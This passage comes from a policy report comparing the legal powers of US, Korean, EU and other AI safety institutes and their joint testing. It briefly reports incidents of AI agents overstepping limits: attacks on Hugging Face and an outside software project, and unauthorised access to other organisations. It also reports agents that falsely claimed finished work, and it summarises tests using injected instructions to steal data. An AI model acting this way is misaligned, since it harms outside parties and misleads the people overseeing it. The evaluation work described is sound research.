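The new bill would require fewer companies to hire an IVO. The requirement would cover only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, which is probably a handful of companies. Developers in the tier below would need an annual audit of whether they had followed their own framework, but no assessment of whether the framework was adequate. Neither requirement would apply to a small company, even if its model was dangerous.

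The IVO requirement would also have no fixed start date. A very large developer would have at least a year to hire an IVO after the under secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. If no organisation ever qualified, the requirement would never take effect. The sponsors seem aware of this, since the bill also orders an annual report on whether a market for IVOs is developing. To encourage firms to enter that market, the bill would protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct.

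In other respects the FRONTIER Act is tougher than the June draft. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would also have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model, including the developer's internal use of it. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. A breach could cost up to $10 million a day.

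If Congress passed both this bill and the AI Security and Innovation Act, the government would have a technical centre with no power over companies and a separate official who could regulate them. The United States divides air safety in a similar way, with one board to investigate crashes and a separate agency to regulate airlines. But the airline regulator can act on the crash investigators' findings. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act's confidentiality clause, the Commerce Secretary might be able to act on a private auditor's warning but not on the same warning from the government's own testers. Congress would need to redraft parts of the two bills together before enacting both.

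Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a more direct method. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would make government testing compulsory before release for any developer above a computing threshold. The Department of Energy would run the testing programme, so the centre would test only models from developers that volunteer.

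### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the leaked bill, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

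Both criticisms look fair when Anthropic's version is compared with the FRONTIER Act. Without licensing, a developer could pick an evaluator whose methods no official had approved. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model first and defend the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's version would require the government to win in court first. In an emergency, a delay of days could matter more than anything else in either bill. The case for Anthropic's approach is that a government may abuse a power to shut down models, and a judge can check that abuse. Anthropic had some reason to worry, because the administration had cut off access to one of the company's models that summer. It also had an obvious commercial interest in making its products harder to block.

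The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The FRONTIER Act would similarly stop states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. In their summary, its sponsors name laws in California, New York and Illinois as the kind they are targeting.

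From the start, state AI laws have complicated efforts to write the centre into law. The Great American AI Act would have overridden those laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". A member of Congress who supported the centre could still vote against a package that cancelled their own state's law. The AI Security and Innovation Act leaves state laws alone, which probably helped it win a unanimous vote.

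### Where the bills stand

Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that nobody expected a vote on AI regulation soon.

The FRONTIER Act had not even got that far. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted Energy and Commerce to take up the bill in September and to add rules on containing models after the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. OpenAI backed the bill's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure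 that would require independent audits of AI models*. But Brett Guthrie, who chairs Energy and Commerce, would not commit to a date and raised the possibility of waiting until 2027, according to Mark (2026), in *No AI regulation until next year*.

In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill in September, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Thune leads the Senate's Republicans, so a bill he sponsored would have better prospects than most. In October Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Her earlier bill with Young had been entirely voluntary.

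| Proposal | Last known step |
|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Unanimous approval by the House Science Committee, June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026; frontier-safety part became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, September 2026 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Introduced in the Senate, 2026 |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune bill | Under negotiation, September 2026 |
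| Cantwell framework | Published October 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Due for revision after the leak, October 2026 |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it has to start from the beginning, and the unanimous committee vote will count only as a sign of support. Democrats take over the majority in January, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). The FRONTIER Act has Democratic sponsors who could carry it forward, but the new majority may want stricter terms.

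The remaining chance to write the centre into law in 2026 is the annual defence bill. Congress nearly always passes it, so members attach measures that would struggle to pass on their own. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which both House texts on the centre would amend, became law as part of a defence bill. In early December, the AI measure lawmakers were discussing for this year's bill was stricter export controls on chips, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). A provision establishing the centre would be short and easy to add, but its supporters would be competing for space with a much bigger dispute.

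### Who else decides in Washington

While Congress considers the centre's status, other parts of the government have taken on much of the authority over testing and access. A presidential order set the voluntary 30-day testing period, and the White House wrote the framework that applies it. The White House also asked developers to withhold models from British testers.

The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy from inside the White House, is also involved in testing and access. Unlike the centre, it has a statutory basis, because Congress created it in the same defence act that contains the National AI Initiative Act. On 4 October Trump added an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

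Both of these officials are closer to the president than anyone at the centre, whose director reports to the head of NIST, who reports to the Commerce Secretary. It makes sense to involve them, because a test may reveal a weakness in the power grid whose seriousness only the intelligence agencies can judge, and NIST has no authority to coordinate a national response. But a developer that receives conflicting requests from the centre and the White House will usually follow the White House, even if the centre's technical staff disagree.

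The two House texts on the centre are meant to give it a say in these discussions. Its director would have a place in any process on AI policy that the Executive Office of the President convened, and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The direct route to the council would help a director whose superiors were withholding an awkward finding. The provision on policy processes might not cover the new task force, since the director of national intelligence works outside the Executive Office. The bills' list of officials whom the centre's director must consult includes the intelligence agencies but does not name the National Cyber Director. The White House could still reject the centre's advice.

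### How much a statute would settle

The AI Security and Innovation Act has made the most progress of these bills. One way to judge it is to ask what it would have changed in 2026 if Congress had passed it a year earlier.

The bill would have prevented the Commerce Secretary from abolishing the centre or removing its duty to evaluate frontier systems. The annual report to Congress would have had to cover the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps, giving members better information when they set its funding. The bill would also have given firmer protection to what developers shared.

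The bill would have done little about turnover among the centre's leaders. It gives the Secretary three months to appoint the first director, but sets no fixed term, no limit on dismissal and no deadline for finding a replacement. A director could still have lasted a few days, with the head of NIST filling in afterwards. The bill also would not have stopped the administration from moving three senior officials to the White House.

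The bill leaves publication to the director's discretion, so it would not have helped the members of Congress who asked in August why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports. Congress could change this by adding one sentence that requires the centre to publish its evaluations with sensitive details removed.

The bill would have changed almost nothing about access. Developers could still have refused a test, and the White House could still have kept its testing framework secret and asked companies not to cooperate with the British. The bill permits the centre to work with foreign institutes, but it would not have let the centre overrule the president or given the British any rights.

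The FRONTIER Act would have limited the White House a little more, by making the Act's emergency orders the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The administration might then have had to give written reasons for an abrupt demand like the one Anthropic received in the summer, if that demand was based on catastrophic risk. The rule would not have applied to informal requests, which companies technically remain free to refuse.

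Passing the AI Security and Innovation Act would still be worthwhile, because it would cost little and make the centre harder to dismantle. But members of Congress might treat it as settling the larger question of who controls testing. The bill permits but does not require the Commerce Secretary to study what further powers the centre should have, and an administration that prefers to run testing from the White House has no reason to start that study.

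## South Korea, the European Union and other legal designs

South Korea has written its AI safety institute into law but has not given it the power to demand access to a model, whereas the European Union's AI Office has that power, backed by large fines. By early December 2026, the Korean act had been in force for a little over ten months and the EU's enforcement powers for four, so both can be compared, cautiously, with institutes that rely on voluntary cooperation.

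### What the Korean act gives the institute

The Korean institute is slightly older than its statute. It opened on 27 November 2024, and the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later. The act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. It merged 19 separate bills, as the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records, and much of it concerns support for industry. The institute gets one article, Article 12, which allows the science minister to operate it in order to protect people's lives, health and property from the risks of AI. Its tasks are:

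- defining and analysing safety risks
- research on safety policy
- research on evaluation criteria and methods
- research on safety technology and standards
- international cooperation
- helping developers to meet the act's safety duty

A decree can add to this list, and the government may fund the institute from its budget.

The institute has therefore gained a defined function and some permanence, two of the six things a statute can provide. Its permanence is limited because Article 12 permits the minister to run an institute but does not require it. A later minister could probably close it without asking the Assembly to repeal anything. The article also does not guarantee funding or make the institute independent.

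It also gives the institute no right to obtain a model. The institute's research on evaluation methods can include testing models, and the Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* lists safety evaluation among staff duties, but a developer can refuse to take part. Kim Myung-ju, the institute's director, told reporters at its opening that it was not a regulator, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Institute Director*.

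The act gives the legal powers to the ministry instead. The Ministry of Science and ICT's official translation (2026) has separate articles on developers' safety duties, investigations and fines. Developers of large-scale systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and monitor safety incidents. They report the results to the minister, according to an analysis from NYCU, a Taiwanese university. Foreign companies operating in Korea must also appoint a local representative to deal with the government, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

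The ministry can demand documents and inspect a company's premises only if it suspects a breach. These powers might produce useful information about a model, but the ministry can't use them for routine testing before launch. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is too small to make a large developer delay a launch, and the government promised companies at least a year's grace before imposing any fines.

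Korean officials called the safety duty for frontier AI a world first, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Their claim is doubtful because the EU had applied similar duties to the most capable models since August 2025.

### What the Korean institute has done

Between January 2025 and April 2026, the institute evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, some of them open-source. It published their names and the kinds of test it had used, but almost no results. The main exception was Kanana, a model from the Korean company Kakao. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reports that this secrecy led some people to question the institute's purpose.

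In June 2026 South Korea's institute began to publish more. A joint report with Singapore's institute examined whether AI agents leak sensitive data while following ordinary instructions. Some agents that performed their tasks well handled data poorly, and some claimed to have finished a job when they had not run the necessary tool. The report identified the models only as A, B and C. Kim said the institute would publish future evaluations as fully as possible unless the company objected, so a developer can still keep a bad result private.

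The institute also gained formal links with three leading American and British developers in the months after the act took effect. The ministry signed agreements with Google DeepMind in April and Anthropic in June, and the institute signed one with OpenAI the day before the Anthropic agreement. The agreements cover shared test methods, Korean-language evaluation and, in Anthropic's case, attempts to make AI agents misbehave. The act may have helped to secure them, but it was not essential, since Google DeepMind also has agreements with the British and American institutes, neither of which has a statute.

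The agreements did not settle the question of the institute's access to models before release. Kim called this an unsolved problem in a November interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. Kim said that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to test something, and that it would need diplomacy and new rules as well as better testing skills. Kim also repeated that the institute cannot approve or stop a release.

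Access has been easier where the government had something else to offer. The institute evaluated models in a state-backed programme to develop Korean foundation models, and took part in assessments of AI that Kakao and the National Assembly planned to use. A government that funds or plans to buy a model can make testing a condition of the contract. This works well with domestic developers, but much less well with foreign companies that need neither the funding nor the government's business.

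Resources are probably a bigger constraint than the law. Lee Jeong-heon, a member of the Assembly, obtained figures showing that the institute's evaluation office had seven staff, six who did all the technical testing and one who dealt with legal matters. The office had five servers with the specialised chips that run AI models, two of them rented from a private cloud company. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026) reports that the institute's 2026 budget was 8.9 billion won, about one-fourteenth of the figure that Lee's office gave for Britain. With this equipment the institute could not thoroughly test the largest models even if their developers handed them over.

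The institute is attached to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory, and depends on it for money and staff. Lee wants the Assembly to amend the act to give the institute legal independence, its own budget and control over hiring. Such a request is unusual for a body that already has a statutory basis, but the single article on the institute leaves these matters unsettled.

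The government's proposed 2027 budget would still give AI safety and trust only 27.4 billion won, less than half of one per cent of the more than 6 trillion won proposed for AI performance and infrastructure. Lawmakers criticised the imbalance in October, and the ministry promised to announce a safety plan in December, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026).

### The EU AI Office's powers

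The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Some of those rules apply to every such model, and others apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failures or misuse could cause serious harm across the Union.

| Article | Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | To assess whether a developer is complying, or when the Act's scientific panel gives good reasons |
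| 92 | Evaluate a model and request access to it | When information from Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When necessary and appropriate; an order to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When a developer breaks the rules, withholds information or access, or ignores a required measure |

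According to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), the Commission can request the documents the Act already obliges developers to keep, plus anything else it needs to check compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the foundation of the system, because the office cannot judge a developer's compliance without knowing what the developer's models can do and how they were trained.

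Article 92 gives the European Commission stronger powers than the British or Korean institute has. The Commission can request access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which software uses to send requests to the model, or by other technical means, including source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing. But the article does not oblige developers to submit new models before launch. The Next Web's report that the Commission could evaluate models before release (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*) is at best uncertain, because the Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the European market.

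Developers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Act gave the Commission no power to enforce them for the first year. All four powers became available on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in 2026 through a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, explains that the delay affected high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

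### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents some of the companies involved, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. According to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 developers, some about safety and others about copyright.

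The summer's incidents gave the office an early reason to use its powers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that Regnier also mentioned the power to recall a model, the first time the Commission had publicly raised it in connection with particular incidents.

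A month later the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the office had requested information on security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already voluntarily supplied documents, which the office had found insufficient.

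This is the clearest example so far of a public body using legal powers because voluntary cooperation had fallen short. Nobody outside the Commission and the companies knows whether the answers were any better. Legal experts also dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The likely difficulty is that the agents were running in tests, while the Act regulates models on the market. If a court ruled that the Act does not cover such tests, the office would have little authority over a model while only its developer is using it.

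By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had formally evaluated a model under Article 92, ordered a developer to change one or fined anyone. Limited capacity may be part of the reason. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each developer that received a request. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models.

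### A developer that says no to Brussels

Suppose an American developer earns €20 billion a year worldwide and already sells a frontier model in Europe. The AI Office wants to test whether the model can plan cyber-attacks, but the developer declines to give it access.

A developer that refuses an informal request from the office faces no legal consequence. The office can propose what the Act calls a structured dialogue, in which it asks about the developer's own tests, safeguards and other precautions. Many disputes would probably end at this stage, because the developer knows what the office can do next.

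The office would normally next send a formal request for information under Article 91. The developer must then supply its test results and technical documents by a deadline. It can be fined for not replying or for giving misleading answers, but it does not yet have to give anyone access to the model.

To get access to the model itself, the Commission must make a request under Article 92, after the AI Office has consulted a board of national representatives. To check compliance, the Commission must be able to show that the information it already has is insufficient, which is easy if the developer ignored the first request. To investigate systemic risk, the office does not have to wait for an unsatisfactory answer. In either case, the request must give its legal basis and reasons, set a deadline and specify the fines for refusal.

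The developer and the office might then disagree about what counts as access. The developer could offer the same API its customers use, but the office would learn much more from a version without safeguards, which Article 92 does not mention. Draft procedural rules described in MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* would cover source code, the servers that host the model, and its weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves). Testers with the weights could remove the safeguards themselves, so developers have good reason to resist handing them over.

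If the developer still refuses, the Commission can fine it up to €600 million, which is 3% of its turnover. The Commission must first tell the developer what it has found and let it respond. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. This process is likely to take many months, and the model can stay on sale throughout.

The Commission's remaining option is to restrict or withdraw the model under Article 93. An order to reduce a systemic risk depends on an evaluation, which the developer has prevented. The power to restrict or withdraw a model does not expressly require an evaluation, but the developer would argue in court that the Commission could not call a withdrawal necessary without evidence that the model was dangerous. The Commission would reply that a company should not benefit from blocking the test. No court has decided the point.

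A developer that ignored a withdrawal order would face another fine. The Commission could collect the fine from a company with European offices and customers, but it could not shut down servers outside the EU.

The AI Office therefore has strong leverage over a developer that wants to keep selling in Europe, as long as the Office has time to wait. Its leverage is much weaker if it needs an answer within two weeks, and the Act does not help it find a dangerous capability before launch unless the developer cooperates.

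### Japan, Singapore, France and the others

Most of the remaining institutes have no statute of their own, although some are part of bodies that do. The arrangements in this table date from 2024 and 2025, and some may have changed.

| Country | Arrangement | Law behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency | The agency has a statute; Japan's 2025 AI law promotes AI, carries no penalties and does not create the institute |
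| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, designated as the national institute | None specific to the institute |
| France | INESIA, which coordinates existing bodies for cybersecurity, computer science, measurement and digital regulation | None of its own; the government chose not to create a new legal entity |
| Canada | Institute inside the federal industry department, working with public research bodies | None |
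| India | A central hub that assigns research to universities and other partners | None |
| Australia | Institute announced in November 2025, inside the industry department | None |
| China | An association of universities, laboratories and state research bodies that represents the country abroad | None for the association; separate rules require some AI services to pass a security assessment |

France avoided the cost of building a new organisation. Its cybersecurity agency and national testing laboratory already have legal duties, staff and equipment, and INESIA gives them a common programme on AI. But each member has its own priorities, and nobody at INESIA can order the cybersecurity agency to drop other work when a new model arrives at short notice. India's hub has the same weakness, since its universities also have to teach and publish research.

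Basing Singapore's institute at a university makes it easy to hire researchers and publish with them. But a university centre has less authority than a ministry when it asks an American company for an unreleased model, and it may find it harder to handle secret intelligence. Its joint study with South Korea suits it because the two teams could test how agents behave without special access from a developer.

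Japan is expanding its institute quickly, although it has not given it a statute. The institute had originally planned to rely on its partners' evaluations. According to Lee's office, it now has 31 staff, aims for 60 by the end of 2026 and eventually wants about 200. A supplementary budget raised its funding to more than 80 billion won, about nine times what the Korean institute receives. In October the two institutes held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 participants, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*. For an institute that does testing, Japan's funding is probably worth more than South Korea's statute.

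China separates the two roles most sharply. Its association takes part in international discussions and has no power over companies. Since 2023, however, the internet regulator has required developers of AI services that can influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials can therefore examine a chatbot before its public release without needing the developer's consent. The checks mainly cover whether its answers contain forbidden political or social content. Few democracies would want to copy that purpose, but the checks show that a government can make testing before launch compulsory for companies that depend on its market.

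### Has legal power produced better access?

The four bodies with the clearest records do not fall in the order that their legal powers would suggest.

| Body | Statute of its own? | Can it demand a model? | Access known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | No | No | Many models before release, some with safeguards switched off; also refusals and interruptions |
| US centre | No | No | Testing before and after release under agreements with several developers |
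| Korean institute | Yes, since January 2026 | No | 42 models by April 2026; still seeking dependable access before release |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | Written information from developers; no known evaluation under Article 92 |

No institute or office with a statute is so far known to have obtained earlier or deeper access to frontier models than the British institute gets through goodwill. When Mythos 5 attacked an outside software project during a British test, the institute's investigators could read the model's full reasoning. The AI Office, which can threaten fines, was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about their own incidents. Reputation also seems to depend more on technical work than on legal status. *AI 안전 평가 선도하는 영국…한국도 국제무대 나설 수 있을까* (김, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft's vice-chair, Brad Smith, named Britain as the country to lead on international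 AI safety standards.

The British institute could have better access because it started earlier, pays for far more specialists or is in the same country as Google DeepMind's headquarters. Its better access is therefore not evidence that statutes do not help. No two institutes of similar size and age, one with legal powers and one without, have asked the same developer for the same model, so the effect of the law is hard to isolate.

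South Korea offers only a weak before-and-after comparison within one country. The institute did most of its 42 evaluations before the act took effect. Its agreements with American developers came soon afterwards, but those developers were making similar agreements with other governments at the time. Because the act gives the institute no right to obtain a model, even a perfect comparison would only measure whether official status makes companies more willing to cooperate.

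The EU is the proper test of whether compulsion works, but four months is too short to judge it. A regulator would normally ask for documents before it asked for a model, so we can conclude very little from the absence of evaluations by December. The powers may also already be having an effect. A developer might answer an informal question fully because it knows a formal one could follow, and outsiders could not tell whether it did so for that reason or out of goodwill.

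If a leading developer gave the AI Office a new model as early as it gave one to the British institute, that would be more informative than the record to date. So would a developer's refusal of a request under Article 92, because the Commission would then have to decide whether it was willing to fine an American company for withholding a model, and possibly to take that model away from its European customers.

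## How national institutes work together

Only six people do the Korean institute's technical testing, so it could not examine every important model even if developers allowed it to. An institute with so few testers can use methods and findings from others through an international network of ten members or through bilateral agreements between governments. This cooperation has produced common methods and several joint tests, but it does not oblige any institute to share models, results or warnings with another.

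### The international network

Governments announced the international network of AI safety institutes at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the United States hosted its first meeting in San Francisco that November. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, records that they committed to share, "as appropriate", research findings, results from domestic evaluations, ways of interpreting tests and technical tools. This wording lets each institute decide what to share.

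In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the group's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade publication MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from their own institutes' names earlier that year. That probably explains the new name better than any change in the network's work, since its joint tests had concentrated on measurement from the start.

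The British and US governments describe the network's purpose differently. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said its mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress". According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US centre takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", and will continue to advocate for US interests. Despite their different motives, members have so far agreed on how to run tests.

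The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. They agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. Few scientists would object to these points. The members left five questions open, including what information evaluators should share and how to test a whole AI system, such as a chatbot with its filters and tools, as opposed to the model inside it.

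The network, whose initials are NAAIMES, met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026). It advises outside evaluators on running automated tests that somebody else has written, but not on interpreting the results. It also does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people to do harm, or tests of how a model tends to behave. The UK institute's most important findings came from these kinds of work, so the members have begun with the part of testing that is easiest to agree on and least sensitive to discuss. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they will next give particular attention to agents.

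### The joint tests

The network has run three joint exercises. The United States took part in the pilot but is not listed as a participant in the later two.

| | Pilot | Language test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2024 | 2025 | July 2025 |
| Institutes | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | The nine members other than the United States | The nine members other than the United States |
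| Models tested | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models in each of two strands |
| Tasks | General knowledge, invented facts, use of several languages | Harmful requests in five categories | Fraud and data leaks; hacking exercises |
| Languages | Several | Ten | Nine for fraud and leaks |

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the language test, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into languages including French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Singapore ran the tests, and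 each institute's speakers then judged the answers in their languages.

On average, the reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but privacy was an exception. For one model, English answers on privacy scored about 14 percentage points below those in the highest-scoring language.

The exercise's most useful findings were about grading. A third AI model also judged the answers, and it disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of them in Japanese, 15% in Telugu, and 5% or less in four of the ten languages. In a typical disagreement, the model being tested began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, and the AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning. If Japan had used an AI judge and another country had used human reviewers, they could have published quite different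 safety scores for the same model.

Human reviewers also need to agree on the rules. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law and found that some prompts no longer made sense. One used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to test whether a model would help someone breach copyright, but the poem's Canadian copyright expired in 2016.

The network published the agent test when it met in Vancouver in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's two strands. In the strand Singapore led, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each language, using simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent but contained a hidden instruction to steal data or a chance to leak a password by mistake.

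One agent passed about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%. Both scores are much lower than in the language test, but not every failure was dangerous. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or could not work the tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out.

When the Canadian institute tested agents in Farsi, one scored 8 points better than it did in English on the tasks about sensitive information. The reviewers attributed this to weaker tool use in Farsi rather than greater caution, because the agent often started a harmful task and failed to finish it. They expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

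AI judges were less reliable when evaluating agents than when evaluating conversations. They disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The exercise also raised doubts about how agents handle sensitive data when nobody is attacking them, so Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) ran a follow-up study of leaks during routine work.

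Britain led the strand on hacking. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-source models on 119 exercises from two public collections. They began with the same set-up, and then each changed different settings. The choice of collection affected the scores most. Removing one of the models' tools or rewording the instructions made no significant difference, and raising the computing allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) produced almost no extra successes.

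Making the models' output more random lowered one model's scores and hardly affected the other's. The detailed results and the closing summary differ on which model's scores fell, so a mistake got through even with nine institutes checking each other's work. In the strand on fraud and leaks, Korea varied the same setting and found no significant effect, so an institute cannot assume that a setting that makes no difference in one kind of test will make none in another.

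Chance also had a large effect. On about half of the exercises in the easier of the two collections, the model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. Two teams that each tried such an exercise once could report opposite results even if neither made a mistake. Running five attempts reduced the uncertainty considerably, but ten reduced it only slightly more.

Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one exercise were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A search of the records found signs of similar technical faults in 13% of one model's failed runs and 40% of the other's. Anyone comparing two institutes' scores would need to check for such faults before attributing the difference to the models or the testers' skill.

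The exercises provide less evidence of how far two institutes' results would differ if they tested the same model separately. Australia and Japan did repeat the Mandarin and Japanese language tests in slightly different computing environments. Otherwise the institutes mostly divided the work, which was a sensible way to learn about methods with limited staff. To find out how closely their results agree, two or three institutes would have to test the same model without consulting each other and then compare their reports.

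Parts of the network's guidance follow from these lessons. NAAIMES advises evaluators always to mark answers by the same criteria, because otherwise differences in scores could reflect the marking rather than the models. But an institute that wants to know the most a model can do may have to adapt its prompts to that model, since a prompt that suits one model can make another look incapable. Two institutes could therefore use different prompts for good reasons and still produce comparable results, provided that both record what they changed and why.

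### Agreements between two countries

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises what the two institutes intended to do:

- develop a shared approach to evaluations
- carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model
- collaborate on research and explore exchanges of staff
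- share information "across the breadth of their activities"
- work with other governments on international standards for safety testing

The two institutes soon went further than the test they had promised. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models were released. They were still working together in July 2026, when they published their assessment of Kimi K3.

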